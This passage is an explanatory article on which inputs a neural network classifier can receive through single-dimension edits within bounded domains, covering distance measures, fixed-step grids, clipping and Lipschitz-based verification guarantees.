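# Which input changes can be reached by editing individual input dimensions within bounded domains

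## What does it mean to edit an input one dimension at a time?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Training on examples sets the many internal parameters that the output depends on, and people read the output as an answer, such as which animal a photograph shows or whether a tumour is malignant. Each number in the input normally has a fixed range. By changing these numbers one at a time, within their ranges, a person or a program can turn one input into others. Two groups of researchers need to know which inputs can be reached this way, after how many changes, and with what effect on the answer. One group looks for small changes that make a network err, and the other tries to prove that no such change exists.

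### Inputs as lists of numbers

A digital image is a table of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a grey image of h by w pixels as a list of hw numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Each number in the list is an input dimension. A colour image needs 3hw numbers, because every pixel has a red, green and blue intensity. The images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour pictures, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a network that classifies them has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 input dimensions. Image files usually store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives the scale from 0 to 1.

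Tables of measurements need even less conversion. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on breast cancer records from Wisconsin. Each row of the table holds nine measurements, so it is an input with nine dimensions.

The ISO/IEC standard *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) classifies the words in a sentence as non-numerical attributes, so software has to convert them to numbers before a network can use them. In a typical language model, a fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's position in a vocabulary list. A learned table with one row per token then supplies each token's embedding, a long list of numbers. If someone alters one number in an embedding, the result almost never matches another row, so the network can still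 process it but no typed text would produce it.

### Domains, boxes and reachable sets

The domain is the set of all valid inputs. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses the domain [0,1]ⁿ, the set of all lists of n numbers between 0 and 1. This domain is a box, meaning that each dimension has its own lower and upper limits, which do not depend on the values of the other dimensions. Some domains are not boxes. For example, if a table records blood group in four dimensions, of which exactly one must be 1 and the others 0, no valid edit can change only one of the four.

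The word "bounded" has two meanings in this literature. In the usual mathematical sense, a domain is bounded if all the numbers in it lie within fixed limits. Such a domain can still have infinitely many members, as [0,1]ⁿ does. ISO/IEC uses "bounded domain" only for a set with finitely many members, such as all colour images of a given size with 256 levels per intensity. For images of the size used in CIFAR-10, that set has 256³⁰⁷² members, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸.

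For example, the input x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), which might represent a strip of three grey pixels, lies in the cube [0,1]³. A single-dimension edit changes only one of the numbers, such as turning x into (0.6, 0.5, 0.9). The reachable set consists of every input that permitted edits can produce from the starting input. If edits can be of any size within the cube, one edit reaches three line segments that cross at x, each parallel to an edge of the cube. Two edits reach three flat squares through x, and three edits reach the whole cube.

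Many search methods permit only fixed-step edits, which add or subtract a set amount τ. Suppose τ = 0.3 and no edit may leave the box. The first and second numbers can then each be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the third can be 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reachable set therefore has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 members, however many edits one makes. These are grid inputs, meaning that each differs from x by a whole number of steps in every dimension.

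The input y = (0.6, 0.5, 0.6) is not among the 36, because 0.6 is not a whole number of 0.3 steps from 0.2. The closest grid input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), which differs from y by 0.1 in one dimension. So y is approximately reachable, to within 0.1, but not exactly reachable. A step of 0.1 would make it exactly reachable. Wu and colleagues state a general lemma that edits with a suitable step can bring any input to within an error bound of any other.

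### Four ways to measure a change

The three numbers change by 0.4, 0 and −0.3 between x and y. Researchers have four common ways to combine such differences into a single distance.

| Distance | How to compute it | From x to y |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | the number of dimensions that differ | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the differences, ignoring signs | 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of the squared differences | √(0.16 + 0 + 0.09) = 0.5 |
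| ℓ∞ | the largest single difference, ignoring signs | 0.4 |

If an edit can be any size, the ℓ0 distance is the smallest number of edits that leads from x to y. If every edit is a step of τ and y is a grid input, the smallest number is the ℓ1 distance divided by τ, which is seven for τ = 0.1. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one dimension, regardless of how many dimensions change.

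A change can be small by one measure and very large by another. Raising all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, the smallest step the file format allows, gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.004 but the largest possible ℓ0 distance. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ0 distance of only 1, while the ℓ∞ distance is at its maximum. The first kind of change can be enough to mislead a network. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known classifier of large photographs err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer could see.

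An edit budget t is the largest number of dimensions that one may change, and the ℓ0 ball around an input x is the set of all inputs in the domain that differ from x in at most t dimensions. This set is not convex, which means that a point between two of its members can lie outside it. With t = 1, for example, both (0.6, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) belong to the ball around x, but the point halfway between them, (0.4, 0.5, 0.75), does not, because it differs from x in two dimensions. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives this as the reason why the usual attack methods, which improve an input by small steps along the slope of the network's scores, often do poorly under an ℓ0 budget.

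### Counting dimensions and counting pixels

If x is a strip of three grey pixels, the change from x to y alters two pixels. If the same three numbers are the red, green and blue values of one colour pixel, the change alters two dimensions but only one pixel. Published budgets differ on whether they count pixels or dimensions. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and regard a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Zhong and Liu follow the same rule and consider it more meaningful for images. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts individual numbers, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 places to edit instead of 1,024. Terminology also varies. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use "pixel" for a single colour value, which Wu and colleagues call a dimension.

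Each colour pixel has three dimensions, so a budget of 20 pixels allows changes to as many as 60 dimensions. Changes to 20 dimensions affect between 7 and 20 pixels. A proof that no edit of up to 20 pixels changes the answer therefore also covers every edit of up to 20 dimensions, but a proof for 20 dimensions does not cover every edit of 20 pixels.

Counting pixels instead of dimensions can distort comparisons between attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares several attacks, including σ-zero, under a pixel budget, although σ-zero tries to change as few dimensions as possible. An edit of six dimensions spread over six pixels is better by σ-zero's measure than an edit of nine dimensions in three pixels, but worse by pixel count. Some of σ-zero's shortfall in such a test may come from this difference in what is counted.

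### Answers, margins and proofs

A classifier computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a classifier for the strip of three grey pixels has two classes, "light" and "dark". The score for "light" is the sum of the three pixel values, and the score for "dark" is always 1.9. At x the sum is 1.6, so the classifier predicts "dark". The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, here 1.9 − 1.6 = 0.3. As we edit the input, we keep measuring the margin from the class predicted at the start, so a negative margin means that another class now scores higher. Some work, including *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, measures the margin from the true class instead, which gives the same value as long as the network classified the starting input correctly.

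Suppose that "dark" is the correct output for x. Raising the first number from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the sum to 2.0, which changes the classifier's output to "light" with a margin of −0.1. The edited input is an adversarial example, which is a correctly classified input altered in a permitted way that changes the model's output. Editing only the third number cannot produce one, because that number cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum to 1.7.

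A classifier is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input in a stated neighbourhood of that input. Whether it is robust therefore depends on the neighbourhood. The toy classifier is locally robust at x if each of the three numbers may move by at most 0.05, because the sum then cannot exceed 1.75, but not if one number may move anywhere between 0 and 1.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove local robustness. In the breast cancer example, De Palma and colleagues let chosen measurements of one patient vary by up to 0.6 and kept the others fixed. The verifier proved that the answer could not change when the first measurement varied, and again when the first five varied together. When they also let the sixth vary, the verifier found an input that changed the answer. They then fixed the sixth and let the seventh vary instead, and the verifier ran out of time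 without a result.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it never returns an inconclusive result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as returning "true" whenever the property is true. This definition shows why neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and a program that searches for adversarial examples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete in this sense, because it can't find any where none exist.

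Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute limits guaranteed to contain the network's true scores, and report a proof if even the worst case within those limits leaves the answer unchanged. For the toy classifier and moves of at most 0.05, the limit of 1.75 on the "light" score is enough to prove that the answer stays the same. A cruder calculation might show only that the score stays below 2, and the verifier would then have to report "unknown" even though the property is true. *FAME* (2026) describes loose limits like this as the reason such methods are incomplete.

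Verifiers can have bugs, so researchers have to test their soundness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of problems for this purpose. Each problem has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof for one is probably faulty. The designers hid some of the counterexamples where standard attacks have trouble finding them.

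### Where the question came from

The question of what edits can reach arose in verification research. Huang and colleagues at Oxford wanted a search that was guaranteed to find a misclassified input if the region around an image contained one. The region could hold infinitely many inputs, so they explored it by repeatedly applying small "manipulations", each of which could change several dimensions at once. Wu and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Oxford and Liverpool, broke manipulations down into "atomic" ones that change a single dimension by a single step τ. A search like this examines only the inputs that its manipulations reach, so it could miss misclassified inputs between or beyond them. Wu and colleagues addressed this with a guarantee for networks whose outputs change at a limited rate.

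### Reaching an input, counting edits and watching the answer

Whether edits can turn x into y depends only on the domain and the permitted edits, not on the network. They can if edits may be any size, but not if each edit must be a step of 0.3.

A target that is reachable in principle may still require more edits than the budget allows. Getting from x to y takes two edits if each can be any size, or seven if each is a step of 0.1. Both routes change two dimensions, so a budget of one changed dimension rules out y.

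The classifier matters only for the answers along the way, which can depend on the order of the edits. At y the sum is 1.7, so the toy classifier answers "dark", as it did at x. Lowering the third number first gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.6), where the sum is 1.3 and the answer is still "dark", but raising the first number first gives (0.6, 0.5, 0.9), where the answer is "light". This point takes only one edit, so any budget that allows y also allows it, yet checking only x and y would miss the "light" answer.

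## Can single-dimension edits turn any input into any other?

Single-dimension edits can turn any input in a box into any other if each edit can set a number to any value in its range. The answer is more complicated if every input along the way must stay close to a given input, or if all edits must be steps of the same size τ.

### Edits of any size

Let x and y be two inputs in a box that differ in k dimensions. Setting each of those dimensions to its value in y, in any order, turns x into y in k edits. After each edit, every dimension has its value from either x or y. Both values are within that dimension's limits because x and y are in the box, and those limits do not depend on the other dimensions, so every intermediate input is valid. At least k edits are needed, because each edit changes only one dimension.

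For example, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.6) differ in three dimensions, which can be edited in six different orders. Together, the six routes pass through eight inputs, including the start and the target. These inputs are the corners of the smallest axis-aligned box that contains both. Any CIFAR-10 image can be turned into any other in at most 3,072 edits, whatever the images show.

The proof depends on a property of boxes: if each value of an input comes from one of two valid inputs, the result is also valid. The proof fails for the blood group stored in four dimensions, where no single edit leads from one valid record to another. In other domains, only some orders of edits are allowed. Suppose two numbers record the shares of a budget that go to two projects, so neither can be negative and their sum cannot exceed 1. Getting from (1, 0) to (0, 1) requires lowering the first share before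 raising the second.

### Staying close to a given input

Questions about robustness usually concern a distance ball, the set of all inputs within some distance d of a given input. Some searches abandon a route once it leaves the ball, so it matters whether a route can stay inside. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) describes a search in which a route can end as soon as the input either gets the wrong answer the search is looking for or lies farther than d from the original image.

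The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge of the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). A route from (1, 0) to (0, 1) stays in the ball if the first coordinate changes first, because it passes through (0, 0). If the second coordinate changes first, the route leaves the ball, because it passes through (1, 1), which is at ℓ1 distance 2 from the centre.

Ordering the edits avoids this. Edits that bring a number closer to the centre's value in the same dimension, or leave it equally far away, come first, and edits that take a number farther away come last. During the first group of edits, no number is farther from the centre's value than it was at the start. During the second, no number is farther from it than it will be at the target, because each number either has reached its target value or has yet to move outward. Since the start and the target both lie in the ball, every intermediate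 input does too, as long as the distance cannot grow when numbers move closer to the centre's values. The route still takes only k edits, and it also stays within the limits of a box.

Distances with this property are called monotonic. *Orthant-Strictly Monotonic Norms, Generalized Top-k and k-Support Norms and the L0 Pseudonorm* (2020) notes that all ℓp distances with p from 1 to infinity are monotonic, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They are monotonic because they ignore signs. *Unitarily invariant norms* (2026) proves, by changing one entry at a time, that a norm (a distance from zero that satisfies the usual rules of length) is monotonic exactly when it ignores signs.

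To see why, suppose an edit moves one dimension of an input from 0.8 above the centre's value to 0.5 above it. The new input lies on the straight line between the old input and its mirror image, which is 0.8 below the centre's value in that dimension. The old input and its mirror image are equally far from the centre. A ball of any norm is convex, so the new input, which lies between them, cannot be farther from the centre than they are.

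The ℓ0 distance is not a norm, but the rule also works for it, because an inward edit cannot increase the number of dimensions that differ from the centre. With a budget of one around x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the straight line from (0.6, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) leaves the ball. The path stays inside the ball if the first number is reset to 0.2, which gives x, and the third is then lowered to 0.6.

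A badly ordered route can leave the ball, but only by a limited distance. In an ℓ1 ball of radius d, no order of the k edits takes the input farther than 2d from the centre, and in an ℓ2 ball the limit is √2 × d. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so every order stays inside it. The order also doesn't matter for a route that starts at the centre, because every edit moves the input outward. Wu and colleagues start their search at the centre.

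Without monotonicity the rule can fail completely. *Orthant-Monotonic Norms and Additive D-Stability* (2026) gives the example of a norm whose unit ball is a parallelogram with corners at (2, 2), (−1, 1), (−2, −2) and (1, −1). Under this norm, changing both numbers by 2 in the same direction is the same size as changing them by 1 in opposite directions. Moving from (2, 2) to another point in the ball requires changing both numbers at once, because no other point in the ball has 2 as its first or second number.

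The same work describes an intermediate class, the orthant-monotonic norms, for which moving outward never reduces the distance as long as no number changes sign. For these norms, the rule must be amended to split any edit that would carry a number past the centre's value into two. The first edit stops at that value, and the second completes the move during the outward phase.

### Edits in steps of a fixed size

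A search program cannot try infinitely many values for each number. Wicker and colleagues therefore used only two instructions, plus and minus, which add τ to a value or subtract τ from it. Wu and colleagues allowed several steps at once. Their manipulations have three ingredients: the step τ, a set X of dimensions to change, and an instruction function ψ, which assigns a whole number to each dimension. The manipulation turns an input α into a new input whose value in dimension i is

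α(i) + ψ(i) × τ if i belongs to X, and α(i) otherwise.

Two lemmas and a definition connect these manipulations with single-dimension edits.

- Lemma 1: for any two inputs α and α′, there are a step τ, a set X and an instruction function ψ such that the manipulation brings α′ to within ε of α, where ε > 0 is an error bound.
- Definition 3: a manipulation is atomic if X contains a single dimension and ψ takes only the values +1 and −1. An atomic manipulation is thus a fixed-step edit.
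- Lemma 2: a finite sequence of atomic manipulations can carry out any manipulation.

Lemma 2 follows from counting steps. A manipulation that raises one number by four steps and lowers another by three is equivalent to seven atomic manipulations, which lead to the same input in any of their 35 possible orders.

The printed definition of ψ mistakenly gives its values as natural numbers, which would permit increases but no decreases. Lemma 1 would then be false. For example, no manipulation could lower 0.8 to 0.2, and the closest result would be to leave 0.8 unchanged, with an error of 0.6. Definition 3 includes −1, so the intended values are evidently the integers, and ψ may be negative in what follows. Wu's 2020 doctoral thesis repeats the mistake.

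### Which targets are exactly reachable?

If every edit changes one dimension by the same step size τ, a target can be reached exactly only if it differs from the starting input by a whole multiple of τ in every dimension. In a box, this condition is also sufficient, because each dimension can be changed step by step while staying between its starting and target values.

Moving from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) means changing the first number by 0.6 and the second by −0.3. With τ = 0.3, the first number rises by two steps and the second falls by one, so the route takes three steps. Any other τ that fits into 0.3 a whole number of times also works, such as 0.15 or 0.1. With τ = 0.2, the first number can reach 0.8 in three steps, but the closest the second can get to 0.2 is 0.3 or 0.1, so the best result misses the target by 0.1.

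Suppose the start stays the same but the target becomes (0.8, 0.5 + 0.3√2), or about (0.8, 0.924). The differences are then 0.6 and 0.3√2. If some τ fitted into the first difference m times and into the second j times, with m and j whole numbers, then m/j would equal 0.6/(0.3√2) = √2. But √2 is irrational, so it is not a ratio of whole numbers, and no such τ exists.

A suitable τ exists if and only if the ratio of any two nonzero differences is rational. If only one dimension differs, τ can equal that difference.

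No τ reaches this target, but smaller steps can come very close to it. Each step in the table divides 0.6 exactly, so the first number always matches its target value and only the second is off.

| Step τ | Steps needed | Final second number | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6/3 = 0.2 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.024 |
| 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086 | 12 | 0.9286 | 0.0043 |
| 0.6/17 ≈ 0.035 | 29 | 0.9235 | 0.0007 |
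| 0.6/41 ≈ 0.015 | 70 | 0.9244 | 0.0001 |

### How large is the error, and how many steps does it take?

Dividing each difference by τ and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the number of steps to take in that dimension. Taking those steps leaves an error of at most τ/2 in that dimension. The total error depends on the distance measure and on k, the number of dimensions in which the start and the target differ. The last column of the table applies the formulas to two CIFAR-10 images that differ in all 3,072 dimensions, with τ = 0.1.

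| Distance | Largest possible error | Two CIFAR-10 images, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | τ/2 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | √k × τ/2 | about 2.8 |
| ℓ1 | k × τ/2 | about 154 |

These formulas assume that the nearest grid input is valid. If it lies outside the box, the next grid input back towards the start is valid, and the error in that dimension can be up to τ. A small enough τ still makes the total error arbitrarily small, which proves Lemma 1 for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

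The lemma does not hold for ℓ0, where the error is the number of dimensions that miss their target values, however small the miss. This error is a whole number, so it can only be below 1 if it is 0, and no τ achieves that for the pair with differences 0.6 and 0.3√2.

The smallest number of steps to a grid input is the ℓ1 distance divided by τ. Each step reduces that distance by at most τ, and a step towards the target reduces it by exactly τ. The ℓ1 distance from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) is 0.9, so it takes three steps when τ = 0.3, as found above, and nine when τ = 0.1.

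Halving τ therefore halves the largest possible error but doubles the number of steps. Leaving aside the complication near the limits, guaranteeing an ℓ2 error of at most 0.1 between any two CIFAR-10 images requires a τ of about 0.0036, slightly less than the 1/255 gap between neighbouring levels in an image file. Turning an all-black image all white would then take about 850,000 steps, compared with 30,720 for τ = 0.1.

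### One step for each pair, or one for all

In Lemma 1, τ can depend on the two inputs, but a search program has to fix τ before the locations of the misclassified inputs are known and use the same τ for every target. Wu and colleagues also fix τ in their search, which rules out endless series of ever smaller steps.

No single step size τ makes every target exactly reachable. For any τ, some valid input differs from the start by τ/2 in one dimension, and edits of fixed size τ can get no closer to it than τ/2 unless the limits of the domain cut a step short. Each such target could still be reached exactly with a τ chosen for it.

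For approximate reachability, by contrast, a single τ works for every pair of inputs once ε is chosen, because the error formulas hold for all pairs. Wu and colleagues could therefore have stated Lemma 1 in a stronger form, with τ depending only on ε, the distance measure and the number of dimensions. The stronger form is also more useful for a search, because it guarantees that every input in the box is within ε of some grid input. Whether a network's answer can change within that distance depends on the network.

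### Does the bounded domain cause the error?

Wu and colleagues argue that the error term ε in Lemma 1 is necessary because inputs lie in the bounded set [0,1]ⁿ, which makes it difficult to reach a precise point when each dimension is a real number. Wu's thesis gives the same explanation.

Even if every number could take any value from minus infinity to infinity, the target would still be unreachable, because the differences 0.6 and 0.3√2 have an irrational ratio. If the limits are restored but each dimension has its own step, two edits reach the target exactly, one of 0.6 and one of 0.3√2. The limits are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the error, which arises because dimensions with real values have to share one step. The explanation is closer to the truth where it mentions real numbers than where it mentions bounds.

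Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems, supports the same conclusion. In *On the Reachability of Quantized Control Systems*, Bicchi, Marigo and Piccoli examine systems that can move only by certain fixed amounts in an unbounded space. The points such a system can reach from a given start are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each corresponds to a finite list of moves. Since the points of a continuous space are not countable, a fixed set of moves must leave most of the space unreached, however many moves the system makes.

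For this reason Bicchi and colleagues distinguish three properties. A point is reachable if some series of moves ends exactly there. It is approachable if, for every ε, some series ends within ε of it, and ε-approachable if this holds for one given ε. Lemma 1 resembles approachability, except that τ may shrink as ε does, whereas Bicchi and colleagues keep the set of moves fixed.

They also prove that the values a fixed set of moves can approach depend on the ratios between the moves. If a single number can go up or down by either of two amounts, and the ratio of those amounts is rational, the reachable values are evenly spaced. Moves of 0.2 and 0.3, for example, reach only values that differ from the start by multiples of 0.1. If the ratio is irrational, the reachable values are dense, so they come arbitrarily close to every number. With moves of 0.3 and 0.3√2, going up five times by the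 larger amount and down seven times by the smaller one changes the number by only about 0.02, and longer combinations produce still smaller changes.

In an unbounded space, then, if each dimension had a second step size whose ratio to the first was irrational, edits could get arbitrarily close to any target without shrinking either step. Most targets still could not be reached exactly. Bicchi and colleagues acknowledge that digital equipment cannot store irrational numbers, and treat the irrational case as a limit that increasingly fine number formats approach.

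### What the limits do change

The limits can make the error larger, though they do not cause it. For example, suppose a number starts at 0.5, has the range [0,1] and changes in steps of 0.3. If the program forbids any step that would leave the range, the number can reach only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the nearest of these is 0.2 away from a target of 1.0. Without the limits, it could also reach 1.1, which is only 0.1 away.

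A program can also clip, which means setting the number to the limit when a step would overshoot it. Wu and colleagues' algorithm does this. In the example, clipping increases the number of reachable values from three to eleven. From 0.8, a step up now leads to 1.0 instead of 1.1. Steps down from 1.0 lead to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and then 0, and steps up from 0 lead to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Together with the original three, these values cover the range from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.1.

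| Grid | Reachable values |
|---|---|
| Through the start, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Through the upper limit, 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 |
| Through the lower limit, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |

In general, as in the table, a number stays a whole number of steps from its start until it is clipped, and after that a whole number of steps from the limit where it was last clipped. Every reachable value therefore lies on one of three grids with spacing τ, one through the start and one through each limit.

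How many reachable values clipping adds depends on whether the three grids coincide. With a start of 0.5 and τ = 0.25, they are identical, so the reachable values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with or without clipping. The grids through the limits always cover the whole range, so with clipping, every value is within τ/2 of a reachable one, including values near the limits, where errors can otherwise be larger.

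The effect of clipping multiplies across dimensions. With τ = 0.3, 36 inputs are reachable from x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) if no step may leave the box. With clipping, the first two numbers can each take eleven values, while the third can take only eight because 0.9 already lies on the grid through 0. The reachable set grows to 11 × 11 × 8 = 968 inputs. It now includes y = (0.6, 0.5, 0.6), which was only approximately reachable before. Getting there takes four steps, three to move the first number from 0.2 to 0, then to 0.3 and 0.6, and one to lower the third from 0.9 to 0.6.

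Clipping can make a target exactly reachable when it would not be in an unbounded space. The differences between (0.2, 0.5) and (1, 0.5 + 0.3√2) are 0.8 and 0.3√2. Their ratio is irrational, so no shared step size τ reaches the target without bounds. With clipping at 1, τ = 0.3√2 reaches it in three steps. One step brings the second number to its target. The other two raise the first number to about 0.62 and then past 1, and the program clips it to 1.

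Even with clipping, the edits cannot reach the earlier target (0.8, 0.5 + 0.3√2). Its first coordinate is at rational distances from the start and both limits, and its second is at irrational distances from all three, so no single τ works for both coordinates.

Reaching the extra values can require a detour. Getting from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, takes four steps, through 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7, so the ℓ1 distance divided by τ no longer gives the number of steps. The detour may also leave the neighbourhood under study. If a search must stay within 0.4 of its starting value of 0.5, it never gets to 0 or 1, where clipping occurs, so it can't reach the extra values.

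Clipping also makes some moves irreversible. Without it, a step in the opposite direction undoes any step. But once a clipped number has gone from 0.5 to 1.0, it can never return to 0.5, because 0.5 lies on neither of the grids through the limits. Moves can be irreversible without limits too. In an example from Bicchi and colleagues, a number that can only go up by √2 or down by 1 can get from 0 to √2 but never back to 0.

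Using two step sizes can also fail when the range is limited. If the range is at least as long as the two steps combined, one of them always fits, and an irrational ratio between them makes the reachable values dense, as in unbounded space. Steps of 0.3 and 0.3√2 meet this condition in [0,1] because they add up to about 0.72. Larger steps may not fit. From 0.5, steps of 0.6 and 0.6√2 in either direction would leave the range, so the number cannot move if the program forbids overshooting.

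Wicker and colleagues' definition requires values to stay within their bounds, but their experiments use a simpler rule, in which plus sets a value to its upper limit and minus sets it to its lower limit. A number that starts at 0.5 can then only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The definition also applies each instruction to all three colour values of a pixel at once, so these are not single-dimension edits. Under the simpler rule, an edited pixel can only become white or black, so a grey pixel, for example, cannot become pure red.

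### Domains that are themselves grids

Single-dimension edits can reach every valid input exactly if the valid values form a grid and τ equals its spacing. Image files, which have 256 levels per colour value, are such a domain. Steps of one level turn any image into any other without error, provided the program uses whole levels rather than rounded fractions. The number of steps is the sum of the absolute differences between the two images' colour values, measured in levels. Going from an all-black to an all-white CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps.

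Huang and colleagues justified searching a finite set of images by noting that colour values are 8-bit numbers. They call a manipulation minimal if splitting it into finer ones would not reveal a different classification, so only the inputs before and after it need to be checked. A search in unit steps can then cover a whole region, although they describe this as impractical.

Larger steps on the same grid can leave some levels unreachable. With steps of two levels, a value that starts even stays even unless the program clips it. Clipping at 255 makes the value odd, and further steps can then reach the other odd levels, so all 256 levels are reachable. With steps of three levels from 0, clipping does not help because 255 is a multiple of 3, so only the 86 multiples of 3 from 0 to 255 are reachable.

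A shared step can also be a problem when the columns of a table have different spacings. Suppose one column gives a patient's age in whole years and another gives a dose in milligrams, to the nearest 0.5. A shared step of 1 can't change a dose of 2 into a dose of 2.5. A shared step of 0.5 can, but changing an age from 41 to 42 then requires passing through the invalid age 41.5. With a step of 1 year for age and 0.5 milligrams for dose, every valid combination is exactly reachable.

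## When does checking a grid of inputs settle the matter for all inputs?

A program that edits an input in steps of τ can test every grid input in a region and still miss an adversarial example between them. The tests prove that the region contains no adversarial examples only if the network's scores cannot change much between a grid input and the inputs around it. Wu and colleagues state this requirement precisely using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input.

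### From a margin to a safe distance

If the score for a class has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two inputs a distance s apart differ by at most L × s. The constant depends on the distance measure. In the toy classifier, the score for "light" is the sum of three pixel values. Its constant is 1 under ℓ1, because a total change of 0.1 in the pixels changes the sum by at most 0.1. It is 3 under ℓ∞, because all three values can rise by 0.1 at once, which raises the sum by 0.3. The score for "dark" is always 1.9, so its constant is 0.

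A margin is the difference between two scores, so it cannot fall faster than the sum of their Lipschitz constants. If the margin at an input is g and the constants are L₁ and L₂, every input closer than g/(L₁ + L₂) gets the same answer. At x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) the toy classifier's margin is 0.3, so pixel changes that add up to less than 0.3 cannot change the answer. This limit is exact here because raising the first pixel by 0.3 produces a tie.

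One test therefore settles the answer for a whole ball of inputs. To settle it for a larger region, one can test inputs whose balls together cover the region.

### Covering a region with balls

Let the region be all valid inputs within a distance r of a starting input α, measured by ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The grid inputs divide it into cells, which are n-dimensional cubes with sides of length τ. The diagonal of a cell, from one corner to the opposite one, has length

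d(k,τ) = (n × τᵏ)^(1/k),

where k is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ the diagonal is simply τ. The last column of the table applies the formula to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so that n = 784.

| Distance | Diagonal of a cell | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | n × τ | 784τ |
| ℓ2 | √n × τ | 28τ |
| ℓ∞ | τ | τ |

Wu and colleagues' covering lemma (Lemma 4) states that every input in the region lies within half a diagonal of some grid input in the region. Half a diagonal equals the largest rounding error given earlier, for inputs that differ in all n dimensions.

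They then call a grid input a misclassification aggregator for a given distance β if it gets a wrong answer whenever any input within β of it does. So if an aggregator gets the original answer, every input within β of it does too.

Wu and colleagues want to find the maximum safe radius, the distance from α to the nearest adversarial example in the region. A program that tests only grid inputs can instead find the distance to the nearest adversarial grid input. If there is no adversarial example, or no adversarial grid input, they set the corresponding distance to a value just above r. The grid distance is never smaller than the maximum safe radius, because grid inputs are a subset of all inputs (Lemma 3).

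The distance from α to the nearest misclassified grid input is also at most half a diagonal larger than the distance to the nearest adversarial example, provided that every grid input is an aggregator for half a diagonal (Lemma 5). In that case, some grid input lies within half a diagonal of the nearest adversarial example and must be misclassified too, so it is at most half a diagonal farther from α.

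The Lipschitz constants show which grid inputs are aggregators. According to Lemma 6, it is enough that every grid input in the region satisfies

d(k,τ) ≤ 2g/(L₁ + L₂),

where g is the margin at that grid input, L₁ is the constant of the class predicted there and L₂ is the largest constant of any other class. This is the safe distance g/(L₁ + L₂) again, with the requirement that it be at least half a diagonal. Theorem 1 puts the pieces together: if the condition holds at every grid input in the region, the grid distance gives the maximum safe radius with an error of at most d(k,τ)/2.

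### What the condition costs

Suppose that every grid input near an MNIST image has a margin of at least 0.5 and that all the Lipschitz constants are 1 under ℓ2. The condition becomes 28τ ≤ 0.5, so τ can be at most about 0.018. Each pixel can then take at least 56 values between 0 and 1, and the whole domain contains more than 10¹³⁷⁰ grid inputs. A larger margin would not help much, because Wu and colleagues compute margins from probabilities, which cannot differ by more than 1. With these constants, τ therefore cannot exceed 0.036.

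Switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ may not allow a larger τ, even though it shrinks the diagonal from 28τ to τ. A change of 0.1 in every pixel is a distance of 2.8 under ℓ2 but only 0.1 under ℓ∞, so a score with a constant of 1 under ℓ2 can have a constant as high as 28 under ℓ∞. With a constant of 28, the largest permitted τ is again 0.018.

A small region contains far fewer grid inputs than the whole domain, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Wu and colleagues prove that solving the problem on the grid takes time polynomial in r/τ and exponential in n.

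### A gap at the edge of the region

The covering lemma is not quite true as stated. It fails, for example, when the input is a single number that starts at 0.5, with r = 0.35 and τ = 0.2. The region runs from 0.15 to 0.85, and the grid inputs in it are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The point 0.85 is 0.15 from the nearest grid input, 0.7, which is more than τ/2 = 0.1. The published proof places each point in a grid cell and uses the corners of that cell, but near the edge of the region some corners lie outside it.

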